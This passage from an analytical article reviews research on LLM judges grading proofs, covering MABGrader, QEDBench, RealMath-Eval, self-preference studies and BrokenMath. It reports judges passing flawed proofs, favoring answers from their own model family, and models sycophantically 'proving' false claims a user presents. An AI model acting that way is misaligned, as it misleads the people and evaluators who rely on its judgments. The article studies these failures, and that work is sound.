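| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.60 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | +1.35 | +1.38 | +0.34 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.73 | +1.81 | −0.98 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | +2.24 | +2.15 | +0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

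Voting hardly changed the bias. The researchers ran the judges at a low temperature, so the gradings varied little from one vote to the next. Using a separate reward model (a model trained to score answers) to choose the best of the 16 gradings didn't help Gemini either. Its bias was between +1.42 and +1.58 with four different reward models.

Rewording the prompt didn't remove the bias either. Ospanov and colleagues tried the prompts from MathArena and ProofGrader, and a third from Luong and colleagues (2025), who built IMO-GradingBench, a benchmark for proof graders, and an automatic grader that uses reference solutions and guidelines. With a vote of 16, Gemini's bias was +1.38, +1.33 and +1.49 under the three prompts.

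MABGrader changes the question. It doesn't ask what mark a proof deserves. It has the model defend every possible mark and then decide which defense is fairest:

1. For each mark from 0 to 7, the model writes a justification and states its confidence.
2. The same model, now acting as a referee, rates how fair each mark is on a scale of 1 to 5. The system converts the rating to a number from 0 to 1.
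3. The system chooses which mark the referee should consider again, and repeats this until it has used up its rounds.
4. The referee's ratings determine the final mark.

The third step uses a standard solution to what statisticians call the multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide a limited number of plays between the machine that has paid best so far and those that might turn out better. Here each possible mark is a machine and the referee's rating is the payout. In round t, the system picks the mark g with the highest value of

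average rating of g + c √(2 ln t / N)

where N is the number of times the referee has already rated g. The second term is large for marks with few ratings, so a mark that was unlucky once gets another chance. Ospanov and colleagues set c to 0.25 and used 16 rounds.

Suppose the referee has rated the case for each of the eight marks once, giving 1.0 (full approval) to the case for a 6 and 0.75 to the case for a 3. In round 9 both get a bonus of 0.52, so the system picks the 6 again. This time the referee finds a problem and rates it 0.25, which lowers its average to 0.625. In round 10 the 6 scores 1.00, including a smaller bonus of 0.38 because it now has two ratings. The 3 scores 1.29, so the system picks the 3.

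Having to write out a case for low marks may make the model less generous, because it would otherwise never consider that case. Gemini's bias fell by about a point and Kimi's by two. Qwen went from 1.73 points too generous to 0.98 too harsh. With 48 solutions and errors of this size, −0.98 is about three standard errors below zero, so it is unlikely to be chance. DeepSeek was already harsh and stayed so.

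Better grading requires more than removing the average bias. The typical errors that would remain after subtracting each judge's bias, calculated from the published figures, show what else changed.

| Judge | Single mark | MABGrader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.17 | 1.97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2.10 | 1.93 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.89 | 1.91 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.41 | 2.64 |

Qwen graded much more consistently, though it also became harsh. Kimi lost nearly all its bias, but its other errors grew slightly. All four models still did much worse than the human experts, whose typical difference was 1.09.

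Ospanov and colleagues say that MABGrader beats ProofGrader by 26.4% in QWK. They ran ProofGrader's prompt on their own four judges with a vote of 16, and 26.4% matches the average of the four improvements. In these results, the method helped the three weaker judges more than the strongest one. The gain was 39% for Qwen, 37% for Gemini, 30% for Kimi and zero for DeepSeek, which was already the best of the four.

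MABGrader also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme. Olympiad problems come with both, but a referee reading a new theorem has neither, and Ospanov and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't apply in that case.

### Training on planted errors

Training may work where prompting fails, but it needs many marked proofs, and experts are slow to produce them. Ospanov and colleagues therefore automated their method for making flawed solutions. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a problem, a reference solution, a marking scheme and a target mark, and it planted errors meant to earn that mark. It then criticized and revised its solution until it approved the result twice in a row or completed five rounds. Experts checked 50 of these solutions, and their marks were within one point of the target on 83%.

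Ospanov and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) two Qwen models on the full set of 200 artificial solutions and ran them with reasoning mode off.

| Model | Setting | QWK before | QWK after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Full | 0.02 | 0.35 | +3.23 | +0.27 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Full | 0.36 | 0.47 | +1.54 | +0.77 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Blind | 0.06 | 0.07 | +0.63 | +0.39 |
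| Qwen3.5-27B | Blind | −0.11 | 0.06 | −3.40 | +0.21 |

In the Full setting, training on a small amount of data improved the smaller model's grading. It had given nearly everything high marks, and afterward it graded about as well as the larger model had before training.

The Blind rows show that signed bias alone can make unsuccessful training look successful. The larger model's bias went from −3.40 to +0.21, but its QWK of 0.06 is barely better than chance. It seems to have learned which marks are typical without learning which proofs deserve them.

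The training problems came from four competitions, including the 2025 olympiad that the original 48 solutions came from. A gain on those problems doesn't show that the models will grade solutions to new problems better.

### Do rubrics fail on university proofs?

Gonzalez and colleagues are much less hopeful about written instructions. They gave their best judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, two rubrics for every problem. The expert rubric allows steps that any specialist would accept, while the course-specific rubric penalizes the solver for using advanced theorems without deriving them. The judge's correlation with the experts was 0.69 under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course-specific one, with mean absolute errors of 0.13 and 0.14. They call this "rubric insensitivity" and conclude that better grading will have to come from fine-tuning or from process supervision, which trains a model on whether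 each step is right, and not from more detailed instructions.

The comparison can't support that much, because the two rubrics are so alike that a judge who followed them perfectly would give most proofs the same mark under either one. Gonzalez and colleagues print both rubrics for a problem about finding a path through a well-connected network. Both give full marks for the same argument: define the set of points reachable after each step, prove by induction that it always contains at least half the network, and trace a path back from the end. A proof that leaves out the tracing or ignores networks with an odd number of points gets 0.9 under both, for a minor oversight. A proof that relies on an advanced result without justifying it gets 0.25 under both.

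The experts also used only the first rubric, so if GPT-5.2 Pro had followed the stricter second one, its marks should have moved away from theirs. The drop in correlation from 0.69 to 0.67 is about what would result if it had followed the second rubric to a modest degree, and a uniform drop in marks wouldn't change the correlation. The judges' marks did fall under the stricter rubric, from an average of 0.957 to 0.926 for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs and from 0.883 to 0.866 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

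Against this, Gonzalez and colleagues report that their experts often took off 0.5 or more when a solver used an advanced theorem to skip the main part of a proof, although the expert rubric didn't require strictness about such theorems. The judges deducted far less, even when the course-specific rubric required a deduction. This suggests the judges were applying their own standards.

To find out whether rubrics work, researchers need to compare the same judge with and without one. Ma and colleagues did this with six judges, and the effect was large for all of them. QEDBench's more serious challenge to the remedies is that GPT-5.2 Pro had a leniency rate of 38% even with a detailed rubric for each problem.

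A defender of better procedures could answer that QEDBench asked for the score before the reasons, while a careful examiner would work through the reasons first. It also used none of the repeated marking or division of labor described above. These are fair points, but the evidence that such methods work comes mostly from olympiad problems, where the proofs are short enough to assign points to each step. Whether they would lower the 38% on graduate-level mathematics is an open question, which someone could test using the published QEDBench proofs and expert marks.

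### Replacing the judge with a proof checker

Formal proof avoids lenient grading altogether. In Lean and similar systems, a small program called the kernel checks each step, and a confident tone has no effect on the result. In the invented exercise, the kernel would reject line 3 because the rule used there requires a proof that 4 is prime.

However, the kernel checks only the statement it receives, and someone has to write that statement. Suppose a translator working on the same exercise leaves out an exponent and writes "if 12 divides n, then 6 divides n". This is true, and the kernel accepts a one-line proof of it. The solver then gets full credit for a much easier theorem. A translator can also write contradictory assumptions, from which every conclusion follows, so the kernel will accept a proof of anything.

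Comparing a formal statement with the original still takes judgment, whether a person or an LLM does it. But it is much less work than marking a long proof, since the statement may be only a few lines long, and experts need to check it only once per problem in a fixed benchmark.

Grading an existing prose proof this way is harder, because someone must translate the argument as well as the statement. A model translating the invented solution might correct the 4 in line 3 to a 2, and the kernel would then accept a proof that the solver never wrote. A correct proof might also be rejected because the model failed to translate it. The kernel also gives no partial credit, so a proof that is one step short gets the same result as nonsense.

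## Whether the judge misses the error or forgives it

A judge that gives 6 out of 7 to the invented proof about n² and 12 may have missed the false claim in line 3, or noticed it and taken off only a point. The first problem requires better error detection, and the second requires firmer rules about deductions. Something other than the mathematics may also have raised the mark, such as tidy formatting, the author's identity or a tendency to please whoever asked.

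Each explanation predicts something different.

| Explanation | What the judge writes about a flawed proof | If someone points out the flaw | If only the formatting or the author's name changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misses the error | Doesn't mention the flaw | The mark falls | The mark stays the same |
| It forgives the error | Names the flaw | The mark hardly moves | The mark stays the same |
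| Something else sways it | Could go either way | Could go either way | The mark changes |

The explanations can also combine. A judge that responds to neat layout may check the steps less carefully and so miss the flaw. Misses should be most common when the judge can't solve the problem itself.

If the judge gives a mark before its reasons, it may detect the flaw only while writing the reasons. A critique that names the flaw is therefore good evidence of forgiveness only if the judge wrote it before choosing the mark.

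### Students' answers and models' answers

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, collected 224 answers that high-school students wrote in exams in September and October 2025, with 16 answers to each of 14 problems on topics such as sequences, derivatives and trigonometric functions. Software transcribed the handwriting and translated it into English, and the team removed answers whose transcription errors might affect the mark. Experts then marked each answer step by step.

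As a control, the researchers had small open models from DeepSeek, InternLM, Mistral, Microsoft and Qwen answer the same problems while posing as a high-school student. They kept 224 of these answers and had experts mark them in the same way. The two sets had a similar mix of weak and strong work.

Four judges marked everything, with a reference solution and a marking scheme for each problem. The table shows each judge's mean squared error (MSE, the average squared difference from the expert's mark), how often it matched the expert's mark exactly, and how often it was off by two points or more.

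| Judge | MSE: students | MSE: models | Exact match: students | Exact match: models | Off by 2 or more: students | Off by 2 or more: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 2.67 | 1.42 | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2.96 | 1.24 | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.28 | 2.55 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.57 | 7.12 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

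All four judges did worse on the students' answers, though DeepSeek did nearly as badly on the models' answers. Vague marking schemes can't be the main cause, because when a second person marked 50 of the students' answers with the same scheme, the two human marks were identical for 41 and one point apart for the other nine.

Mao and colleagues call the gap a potential "in-group bias". If so, the bias isn't toward a judge's own model family. Gemini and GPT-5.2 had the largest gaps in proportion to their errors, even though none of the model-written answers came from Google or OpenAI. DeepSeek and Qwen had the smallest, even though models from their families wrote some of the answers. The gap may not extend to other subjects. In the German law study by Nagl and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini's typical error was larger on answers by models than on answers by people.

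The researchers suggest that students' mistakes are harder to grade because they are less predictable. To measure predictability, they split flawed passages into steps and gave a small Qwen model everything up to a certain step. They then took the model's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one) and recorded the highest one given to any token in the step that actually followed. This averaged 0.33 for the models' mistakes and 0.11 for the students'. Longer steps tend to score higher because they have more chances to include a likely token. But the students' steps were also less predictable by perplexity, which averages over the whole step and is lower for more predictable text. It was 17 for the models' steps and 90 for the students'.

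Unfamiliar reasoning could plausibly make a judge miss errors, but these figures compare students with models as groups, so they don't show that the judges went wrong on the answers that were hardest to predict. The judges' own comments are more direct evidence, and some suggest that the judge followed the student's reasoning quite well.

### Naming the mistake and giving the marks anyway

Gemini was off by two points or more on 64 of the students' answers. Mao and colleagues reviewed all 64 and corrected the expert marks they found unreasonable. They present four of the answers in detail, each marked out of 14, and Gemini over-scored all four.

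In one problem, students had to simplify a trigonometric function, find some of its properties and prove an inequality about it. One student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x and did the rest of the work on the wrong function. The expert gave 2 points and Gemini gave 11. Gemini identified the wrong substitution and called it a "major error". It then gave partial credit for the later steps because they followed logically from the mistake, a practice examiners call "error carried forward". It even observed that the wrong function happened to have the same minimum as the right one over the interval in question.

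Some examiners would also give that credit, but this marking scheme was cumulative. A line worth 3 points meant that everything up to that line was correct, so the scheme did not allow credit for work that carried an error forward. Gemini found the mistake but applied a more generous rule than the one it was given.

In another case, a student had to find the starting value that makes a sequence geometric, where each term is a fixed multiple of the one before. The student found the right value by checking the first three terms but never proved that the pattern continues. In the second part, the student left out a term when adding up a related series. The first term is 2 by the student's own formula, but the student's formula for the sum gives 0 when there is only one term. Gemini mentioned both faults, taking off one point for the missing proof and three for the wrong sum. It gave the solution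 10 points, while the expert gave it 5.

Gemini gave a geometry answer 14 and the expert gave it 9. The student had jumped from the law of cosines to the conclusion that all three sides of a triangle are equal. Gemini wrote that the algebra was missing but implied by the reference to the law. The expert also wanted the student to explain why one of the conditions offered was unsuitable and to show that the triangle was unique.

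The remaining case involves the same sequence problem. The student set up an equation, wrote "Solving gives: a = 1" and left the second part blank. Gemini gave 7 points, describing the first part as a valid alternative method, while the expert gave 1. Gemini seems not to have recognized that anything was missing, such as the case where the terms are all equal. Its view of the method isn't absurd, though. The student's equation is

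4a₁(1 − qⁿ) + (1 − q) = a₁(1 − qⁿ⁺¹)

where a₁ is the first term and q is the fixed multiple. If it holds for every n, the terms containing qⁿ must match, which gives q = 4, and the remaining terms then give a₁ = 1. The skipped algebra works. The expert gave marks for what was on the page, while Gemini gave them for what a competent student could have written there.

Gemini therefore named at least one relevant fault in three of the four cases. Mao and colleagues conclude that the judge struggles less with finding errors than with deciding how heavily to penalize them. The printed examples fit that conclusion, but four examples chosen as illustrations can't show how common the pattern is.

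Their classification of all 64 cases doesn't settle whether the judge misses errors or forgives them either. They attribute 26 cases to the severity of errors, 20 to logical rigor, and 18 to missing steps or other departures from the expected write-up. The logical-rigor category is supposed to cover gaps that the judge overlooked, but it includes the sequence answer in which Gemini mentioned both faults.

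A model proposed a category for each case before people corrected it, and its instructions favored forgiveness as the explanation. The descriptions of all three categories assume a strict expert and a lenient judge, and the instructions restricted the catch-all category to discrepancies unrelated to strictness. Cases where the judge misread a step or was too harsh would not fit any category well. The paper does not report signed bias, so it is unclear what share of the 64 answers Gemini over-scored.

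A more useful count would be how often Gemini's comments mention the error the expert marked down. Mao and colleagues plan to release the 64 cases, so someone else could make that count.

### Telling the judge to check first

If judges mainly miss errors, an instruction to look for them should help. Mao and colleagues prompted the judge to verify the student's work step by step before marking it. Severe grading errors rose from 28.7% to 34.8% of the students' answers, and exact matches fell from 37.7% to 35.3%.

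That seems to count against the idea that judges miss errors, but the prompt told the judge both to find the first error and to check whether the later steps were consistent with it. The second instruction encourages the kind of credit Gemini gave for the trigonometry answer. The extra checking may have revealed more errors while giving the judge more reasons to excuse them.

The researchers also tried showing the judge two marked answers to the same problem, one high-scoring and one low-scoring. If a judge sees the errors but doesn't know how many marks the experts deduct for them, the examples should help. They made little difference. Gemini's rate of severe errors fell from 28.7% to 26.0%, Qwen's rose from 26.3% to 27.5%, and both judges still matched the expert on fewer than 40% of the students' answers. But one low-scoring answer shows how much the experts deduct for only a few mistakes,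 and the next student may make different ones.

A cleaner experiment would tell the judge where each error is and ask only for the mark. If its marks then matched the experts', it had been missing errors, but if they stayed high, it had been forgiving them. Most of the data needed already exists, because the experts labeled the students' answers step by step.

### Separating the findings from the mark

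Some grading systems record errors and marks separately, which makes it easier to detect when a judge forgives an error. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei et al., 2026) proposes publishing research as a structured package of claims, code and results that AI agents can work with directly. An AI "Rigor Auditor" checks whether the evidence in a package supports its claims, without running any code. It marks six qualities from 1 to 5, including the relevance of the evidence and the soundness of the method. It also lists its findings, quotes the passage behind each one and labels each finding critical, major, minor or a suggestion.

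The overall grade depends on the average of the six marks and on a minimum for each quality. The minimums matter because an average can hide a serious fault. Five marks of 4 and one of 1 still average 3.5. But a minimum works only if the auditor lowers the mark for the flawed quality. If it labels a flaw critical but still gives that quality a 4 like the other five, the average stays at 4 and the package passes every minimum.

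Software could enforce the connection, for example by capping a quality at 2 whenever the list contains a critical finding about it. The judge would then decide only what is wrong and how serious it is, not how many marks to take off. This would help with a judge that finds errors and forgives them, but not with one that misses them. A lenient judge could also avoid the cap by calling a critical flaw "major". Gonzalez and colleagues' six-mark scale has the same weakness, since a judge can pass a false statement by calling it an oversight.

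### Marks given before reasons

QEDBench's judges gave their marks before their reasons, which makes the reasons hard to interpret. A second prompt showed each judge its own mark and told it to justify it. Gonzalez and colleagues used two prompts to keep the output easy to process and to separate the mark from any reasons the judge might invent afterwards.

As a result, QEDBench's main figures can't show whether a judge had detected a flaw when it chose the mark. The judge may have found an error only while writing the justification, and a justification that mentions no error may have been written to support the mark already given. GPT-5.2 Pro gave partial credit to attempts that it described as containing no proof, but it probably wrote those descriptions after choosing the marks.

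The figures also don't show how the judges would have done if they had all worked through the proof in writing first. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.2 Pro can work through some of it in hidden reasoning before they answer, while Llama 4 Maverick has no such step. This could explain part of the difference between their leniency rates, which are 38.0% and 74.8% respectively.

In other runs, Gonzalez and colleagues let judges write an analysis before or after deciding. They report that the judges frequently identified substantial flaws in the university-level proofs and still passed them or marked them too generously, the same pattern as in Gemini's comments on the students' answers. They don't say how many analyses showed this, or whether it was as common when the analysis came first. The runs therefore show that judges do forgive errors they have noticed, but not how much of the 38% this explains.

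### Does a proof look better than it is?

Mathematicians write most papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language that uses commands and symbols for formulas. A proof with a lot of LaTeX looks technical whether or not it is correct. Gonzalez and colleagues measured the correlation between the density of LaTeX in each proof and the marks from three judges. It was +0.169 for Qwen 2.5 Max, +0.157 for Llama 4 Maverick and −0.036 for GPT-5.2 Pro.

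The researchers interpret the positive correlations between formula density and judges' marks as "proof by intimidation", but these may partly reflect quality. If good proofs contain more formulas than bad ones, even a perfect judge's marks would rise with density. This explanation is less likely because the correlation for GPT-5.2 Pro, whose marks follow the experts' most closely, is not positive, as it should be if denser proofs were better. A better test would compare density with each judge's error, which is the judge's mark minus the expert's.

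In any case the effect is small. Going by the squared correlations, LaTeX density could account for about 3% of the variation in Qwen's marks and 2.5% in Maverick's. Maverick passes three-quarters of the proofs that experts fail, and density can explain very little of that.

Mao and colleagues ran a stronger test, which changed only how students' answers were written. They took 72 answers where Gemini's grade had differed from the expert's by at least two points and had a model rewrite each one like a textbook, with formal wording and numbered steps, while keeping every error and omission. Gemini was still off by at least two points on 64 of the rewritten answers and matched the expert on only two.

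Even the improvement on the other eight may not be due to style. The researchers chose the answers because Gemini had misjudged them, so some marks would probably have moved closer to the experts' if Gemini had graded the same answers again. Rough presentation therefore wasn't the main reason for Gemini's mistakes. But the experiment doesn't show whether polished writing raises a judge's marks, because the researchers don't report whether the marks went up or down. Testing that would require rewriting a random sample of wrong answers and comparing the judge's average marks before and after.

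### Judges marking their own work

A judge might also favor work by its own model family, as o4-mini seemed to do with OpenAI's solutions to the 2025 olympiad. Gonzalez and colleagues estimated how much extra credit a judge gives its own family, on the scale from 0 to 1, using a regression that controls for the expert's mark, each judge's general strictness and differences between individual proofs.

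| Family | Judge | Solver | Extra credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Pro | +0.033 |
| Claude | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.002 |
| GPT | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5 Pro | −0.009 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | −0.014 |

QEDBench calls these effects negligible, which is fair for three of the families. Gemini's extra 0.033 is small too, but experts gave its proofs 0.91 on average, so it is more than a third of the 0.09 that was left to add. Gemini 3.0 Pro is also the only model in the table that graded its own proofs rather than those of a related model. One model is too few to show that this explains Gemini's result, but the result is a reason not to treat QEDBench as proof that self-preference is harmless.

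Studies of other tasks have found much larger effects. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used tasks in which software can check whether an answer meets each requirement. When an answer failed a requirement, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it themselves. At that rate, a judge that wrongly passes 20% of other models' failures would pass over 30% of its own. On a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

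Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on 100 general questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. Strong models may prefer their own answers simply because those answers are better, so the researchers looked for pairs of equal quality:

1. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers averaged the two scores.
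2. Two answers to the same question counted as equal if their averages were within 0.25 points.
3. A judge chose between its own answer and an equally good one by another model.
4. The researchers compared how often it chose its own answer with a baseline from pairs that didn't include its answers.

They also required a judge to pick the better answer at least 80% of the time when the two were far apart in quality, because a judge that chose at random would otherwise look fair.

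More capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more biased. Having judges score separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The definition of "equal" is somewhat unreliable, because the two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer. Preferring one good way to clean a showerhead over another is also more like breaking a tie than passing a false proof.

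By contrast, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found less self-preference in larger models than in smaller ones, measured against reference judgments of quality. Both results can be true, because size is only a rough guide to capability and the studies used different models and measures. Together, they give little reason to assume that newer judges will be fairer.

A judge may not need to know that it wrote an answer to favor it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had judges rank the same medical answers with and without the names of the models that wrote them. Revealing the names slightly weakened the judges' bias toward their own answers, by about 8%, though it should have strengthened the bias if judges were favoring their own name. Judges also favored answers from their own family about as much as their own answers.

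Repeated misunderstandings would explain a model's preference for its own answers better than loyalty would. A model that misunderstands a requirement when it writes an answer will probably misunderstand it again when it grades one, and so pass its own error. Some self-preference would then come from missed errors, and hiding the author's name from the judge would not prevent it.

### Is sycophancy the right word?

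Sycophancy usually means telling people what they want to hear, but Gonzalez and colleagues say a judge falls into the "Sycophancy Trap" when it rewards authoritative-looking LaTeX despite broken logic. They cite the leniency rates of Maverick and GPT-5.2 Pro as evidence.

A leniency rate shows that a judge passed bad proofs, but not why. The correlation with LaTeX density is more direct evidence, but it is weak for Maverick and absent for GPT-5.2 Pro. Even a judge that was always swayed by impressive formatting would be gullible rather than sycophantic, since nobody has told it what they hope to hear. The only preference stated in QEDBench's prompt is that the judge be "a strict academic evaluator", so a judge eager to please would have failed more proofs.

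The term fits better in *BrokenMath*, where Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) define sycophancy as uncritically accepting a user's false statement. They took 504 problems from 2025 competitions and had GPT-5-mini turn each one into a false but plausible claim, which a former olympiad medalist then checked and refined. For example, the olympiad problem described at the start asks for a proof that a polynomial has a nonreal root, and the false version asks for a proof that the polynomial has none. They counted a response as sycophantic if the model didn't notice that the claim was false and "proved" it.

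GPT-5 did this 29.0% of the time, the lowest rate of ten models, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did it 70.2% of the time. Most models did worse on problems whose true version they had failed to prove. The table shows some results for the 321 problems that originally asked for a proof.

| Model | All proof problems | True version solved | True version not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 78.8% | 55.6% | 83.5% |
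| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.3% | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| o4-mini | 57.6% | 37.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43.0% | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 21.5% | 47.7% |

Much of this could be inability rather than deference, because a model that can't solve a problem will often fail to see that a claim about it is false. Petrov and colleagues point out that models also accept false claims about problems they can solve. However, the study used a small LLM judge to decide which problems a model had solved. If that judge was too generous, it counted some problems as solved that the model never understood, and some of the apparent sycophancy on "solved" problems comes from confusion.

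DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell by about 34 percentage points when the prompt instructed it to check the statement before trying to prove it, which is better evidence of deference. The model could evidently detect many of the false claims but hadn't questioned them when the user asked for a proof.

Even here, pleasing the user can't be the only cause. Petrov and colleagues also asked models to propose a theorem, secretly replaced the reply with a false one, and then asked for a proof, so the mistake appeared to be the model's own. Models accepted false theorems up to 15.6% more often in this setup than when the theorems came from the user.

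These experiments test models that write proofs, but a judge can make a similar mistake when it marks them. The researchers had two Qwen models write four responses to each false claim and then choose the best one by comparing them in pairs. The models often chose a "proof" of the false claim over a more truthful response. On QEDBench, DeepSeek-V3 similarly accepted a counterexample as valid but took off marks because the question had asked for a proof. In both cases, the judge seems to have rewarded doing what the question asked over being right. That is closer to the usual meaning of sycophancy, though the judge is deferring to the question rather than to a person's feelings.

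To test whether judges also defer to people, researchers could have each judge mark the same flawed proofs under two prompts. One would be neutral, and in the other the user would say they wrote the proof and hope to submit it for publication next week. If the judge passed more of the proofs under the second prompt, it would be sycophantic in the ordinary sense.

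## What over-scoring does to rankings, selection and training

If a judge over-scores every solver by the same amount, the better solver should still rank higher, so the over-scoring might not matter to someone who only wants to know which of two models writes better proofs.

For a judge with constant error rates, this defence is right about the order but wrong about the distance. Rearranging the earlier formula for a judge's pass rate, q, gives

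q = L + (1 − L − H)p

where p is the share of the solver's proofs that experts pass, L the leniency rate and H the harshness rate. Subtracting one solver's pass rate from another's cancels the L at the front:

q₁ − q₂ = (1 − L − H)(p₁ − p₂)

The solvers stay in the same order as long as L + H is below 1, meaning the judge passes sound proofs more often than flawed ones. But the gap between their scores shrinks to 1 − L − H times its true size. Adding the same amount to both scores would leave the gap unchanged, but a lenient judge adds more to the weaker solver's score because that solver has more flawed proofs that can pass.

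On QEDBench, experts passed 86.4% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs and 76.8% of GPT-5 Pro's, a gap of 9.6 percentage points. The table shows how much of that gap would remain under each judge's overall error rates. The last column shows how many proofs each solver would need for the expected gap to be twice its standard error, assuming the proofs are independent.

| Grader | 1 − L − H | Expected gap, in points | Proofs needed per solver |
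|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1 | 9.6 | 130 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.53 | 5.1 | 460 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.48 | 4.6 | 620 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.23 | 2.2 | 1,050 |

QEDBench's 272 problems are enough for the experts to separate these two solvers, but not for any of the three judges. A team can cheaply get more marks from a judge, but it also needs more problems, and good unpublished problems are scarce.

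### When the judge is kinder to one solver

All of this assumes the judge is equally lenient with every solver. Gonzalez and colleagues published the pass rate each judge gave each solver, so we can check that assumption.

| Judge | Gemini 3.0 Pro | GPT-5 Pro | o3-deep-research | Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.2% | 93.4% | 97.4% | 93.0% | 68.8% |
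| Qwen 2.5 Max | 94.9% | 93.4% | 95.6% | 87.2% | 57.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.5% | 91.9% | 81.5% | 77.6% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 96.3% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 75.5% | 50.2% |
| Grok 4 | 93.8% | 89.7% | 72.8% | 71.4% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 91.2% | 89.3% | 71.4% | 70.3% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.6% | 88.9% | 75.8% | 67.8% | 43.9% |

DeepSeek-V3 reverses the top two solvers. With constant error rates, it would have put Gemini 4.6 points ahead, but it put GPT-5 Pro 4.3 points ahead, a discrepancy of roughly three standard errors. Qwen ranks o3-deep-research first, although the experts put it no higher than third. GPT-5.2 Pro keeps the experts' top two in order but separates them by only 1.9 points. If it ranked them by average mark, they would tie at 0.93, whereas the experts' averages were 0.91 and 0.84.

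Every judge over-scored GPT-5 Pro, by 12 to 17 points, while scores for Gemini ranged from 2 points too low to 12 too high. Some of this gap is expected because GPT-5 Pro had more flawed proofs, but a constant leniency rate can't account for all of it. Experts failed 23.2% of GPT-5 Pro's attempts. GPT-5.2 Pro, as a judge, must have passed at least 54% of those flawed attempts (12.5% of all attempts), even assuming it passed every sound one. Its leniency rate across all solvers is 38%. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3 gives at least 52%, compared with 39.6% across all solvers.

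Judges from every company passed GPT-5 Pro proofs that experts rejected, so a preference for their own model family doesn't explain the pattern. GPT-5 Pro's errors may be harder to spot, its writing may be more convincing, or the experts may have graded some of its proofs too harshly. The pass rates can't distinguish these explanations.

Maverick's leniency varies even more. It passed 97.4% of o3-deep-research's attempts, while the experts passed at most 76.8%, so it must have passed at least 89% of the flawed ones. It passed 69% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's attempts overall, and probably a smaller share of the flawed ones, because a judge with any skill passes flawed proofs less often than sound ones.

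Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that a model's apparent competence can vary dramatically depending on the judge, and they recommend combining several judges. Averaging all seven restores the correct order at the top, with Gemini at 93.4% and GPT-5 Pro at 91.1%, but the 2.3-point gap between them is about a quarter of the 9.6-point gap in the experts' scores.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

If the problem is a known distortion, the obvious remedy is to undo it with the correction that Jain and colleagues used for feedback on students' programs:

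p = (q − L) / (1 − L − H)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction works on QEDBench as a whole only because L and H come from the same proofs. Applying it to one solver at a time is a fairer test. The corrected figures below are calculated from the published rates.

| | Gemini 3.0 Pro | GPT-5 Pro | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
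| Experts | 86% | 77% | at least 22% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, corrected | 100% | 96% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3, corrected | 94% | 102% | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, corrected | 103% | 82% | −26% |

(The minimum of 22% follows from the overall expert pass rate of 67.7%, since no solver except Gemini exceeded 76.8%.)

GPT-5.2 Pro's uncorrected figure for GPT-5 Pro was 12.5 points too high, and the correction increases the error to 19 points. The judges are more lenient with the strong solvers' flawed proofs than with the weak solver's, so a formula that assumes one leniency rate for all solvers exaggerates the differences between them. The error in the 96% figure is harder for a user to notice than the error in the −26% figure, because 96% is a plausible pass rate.

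The correction also magnifies sampling error. Writing Var for the squared standard error of each measured rate, the standard error of the corrected p is approximately

√[Var(q) + (1 − p)² Var(L) + p² Var(H)] / (1 − L − H)

Suppose a team wants to estimate a solver's true pass rate to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, and the true rate is about 50%. Judge marks cost little, so the team can collect enough of them to make Var(q) negligible, and nearly all the uncertainty then comes from L and H. To measure L and H well enough, the team needs about 890 expert-marked proofs, half of them failures, with a judge like GPT-5.2 Pro, and about 3,300 with a judge like Maverick.

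Having experts mark the solver's own work would take 400.

So measuring the judge is worthwhile only if the team reuses L and H for later solvers, with the benefit starting at the third solver for GPT-5.2 Pro and the ninth for Maverick. Reusing them is valid only if leniency doesn't vary between solvers, but on QEDBench it clearly does.

A safer method takes a random sample of the new solver's proofs, has experts mark them, and sorts them by the judge's verdict. The estimate is then

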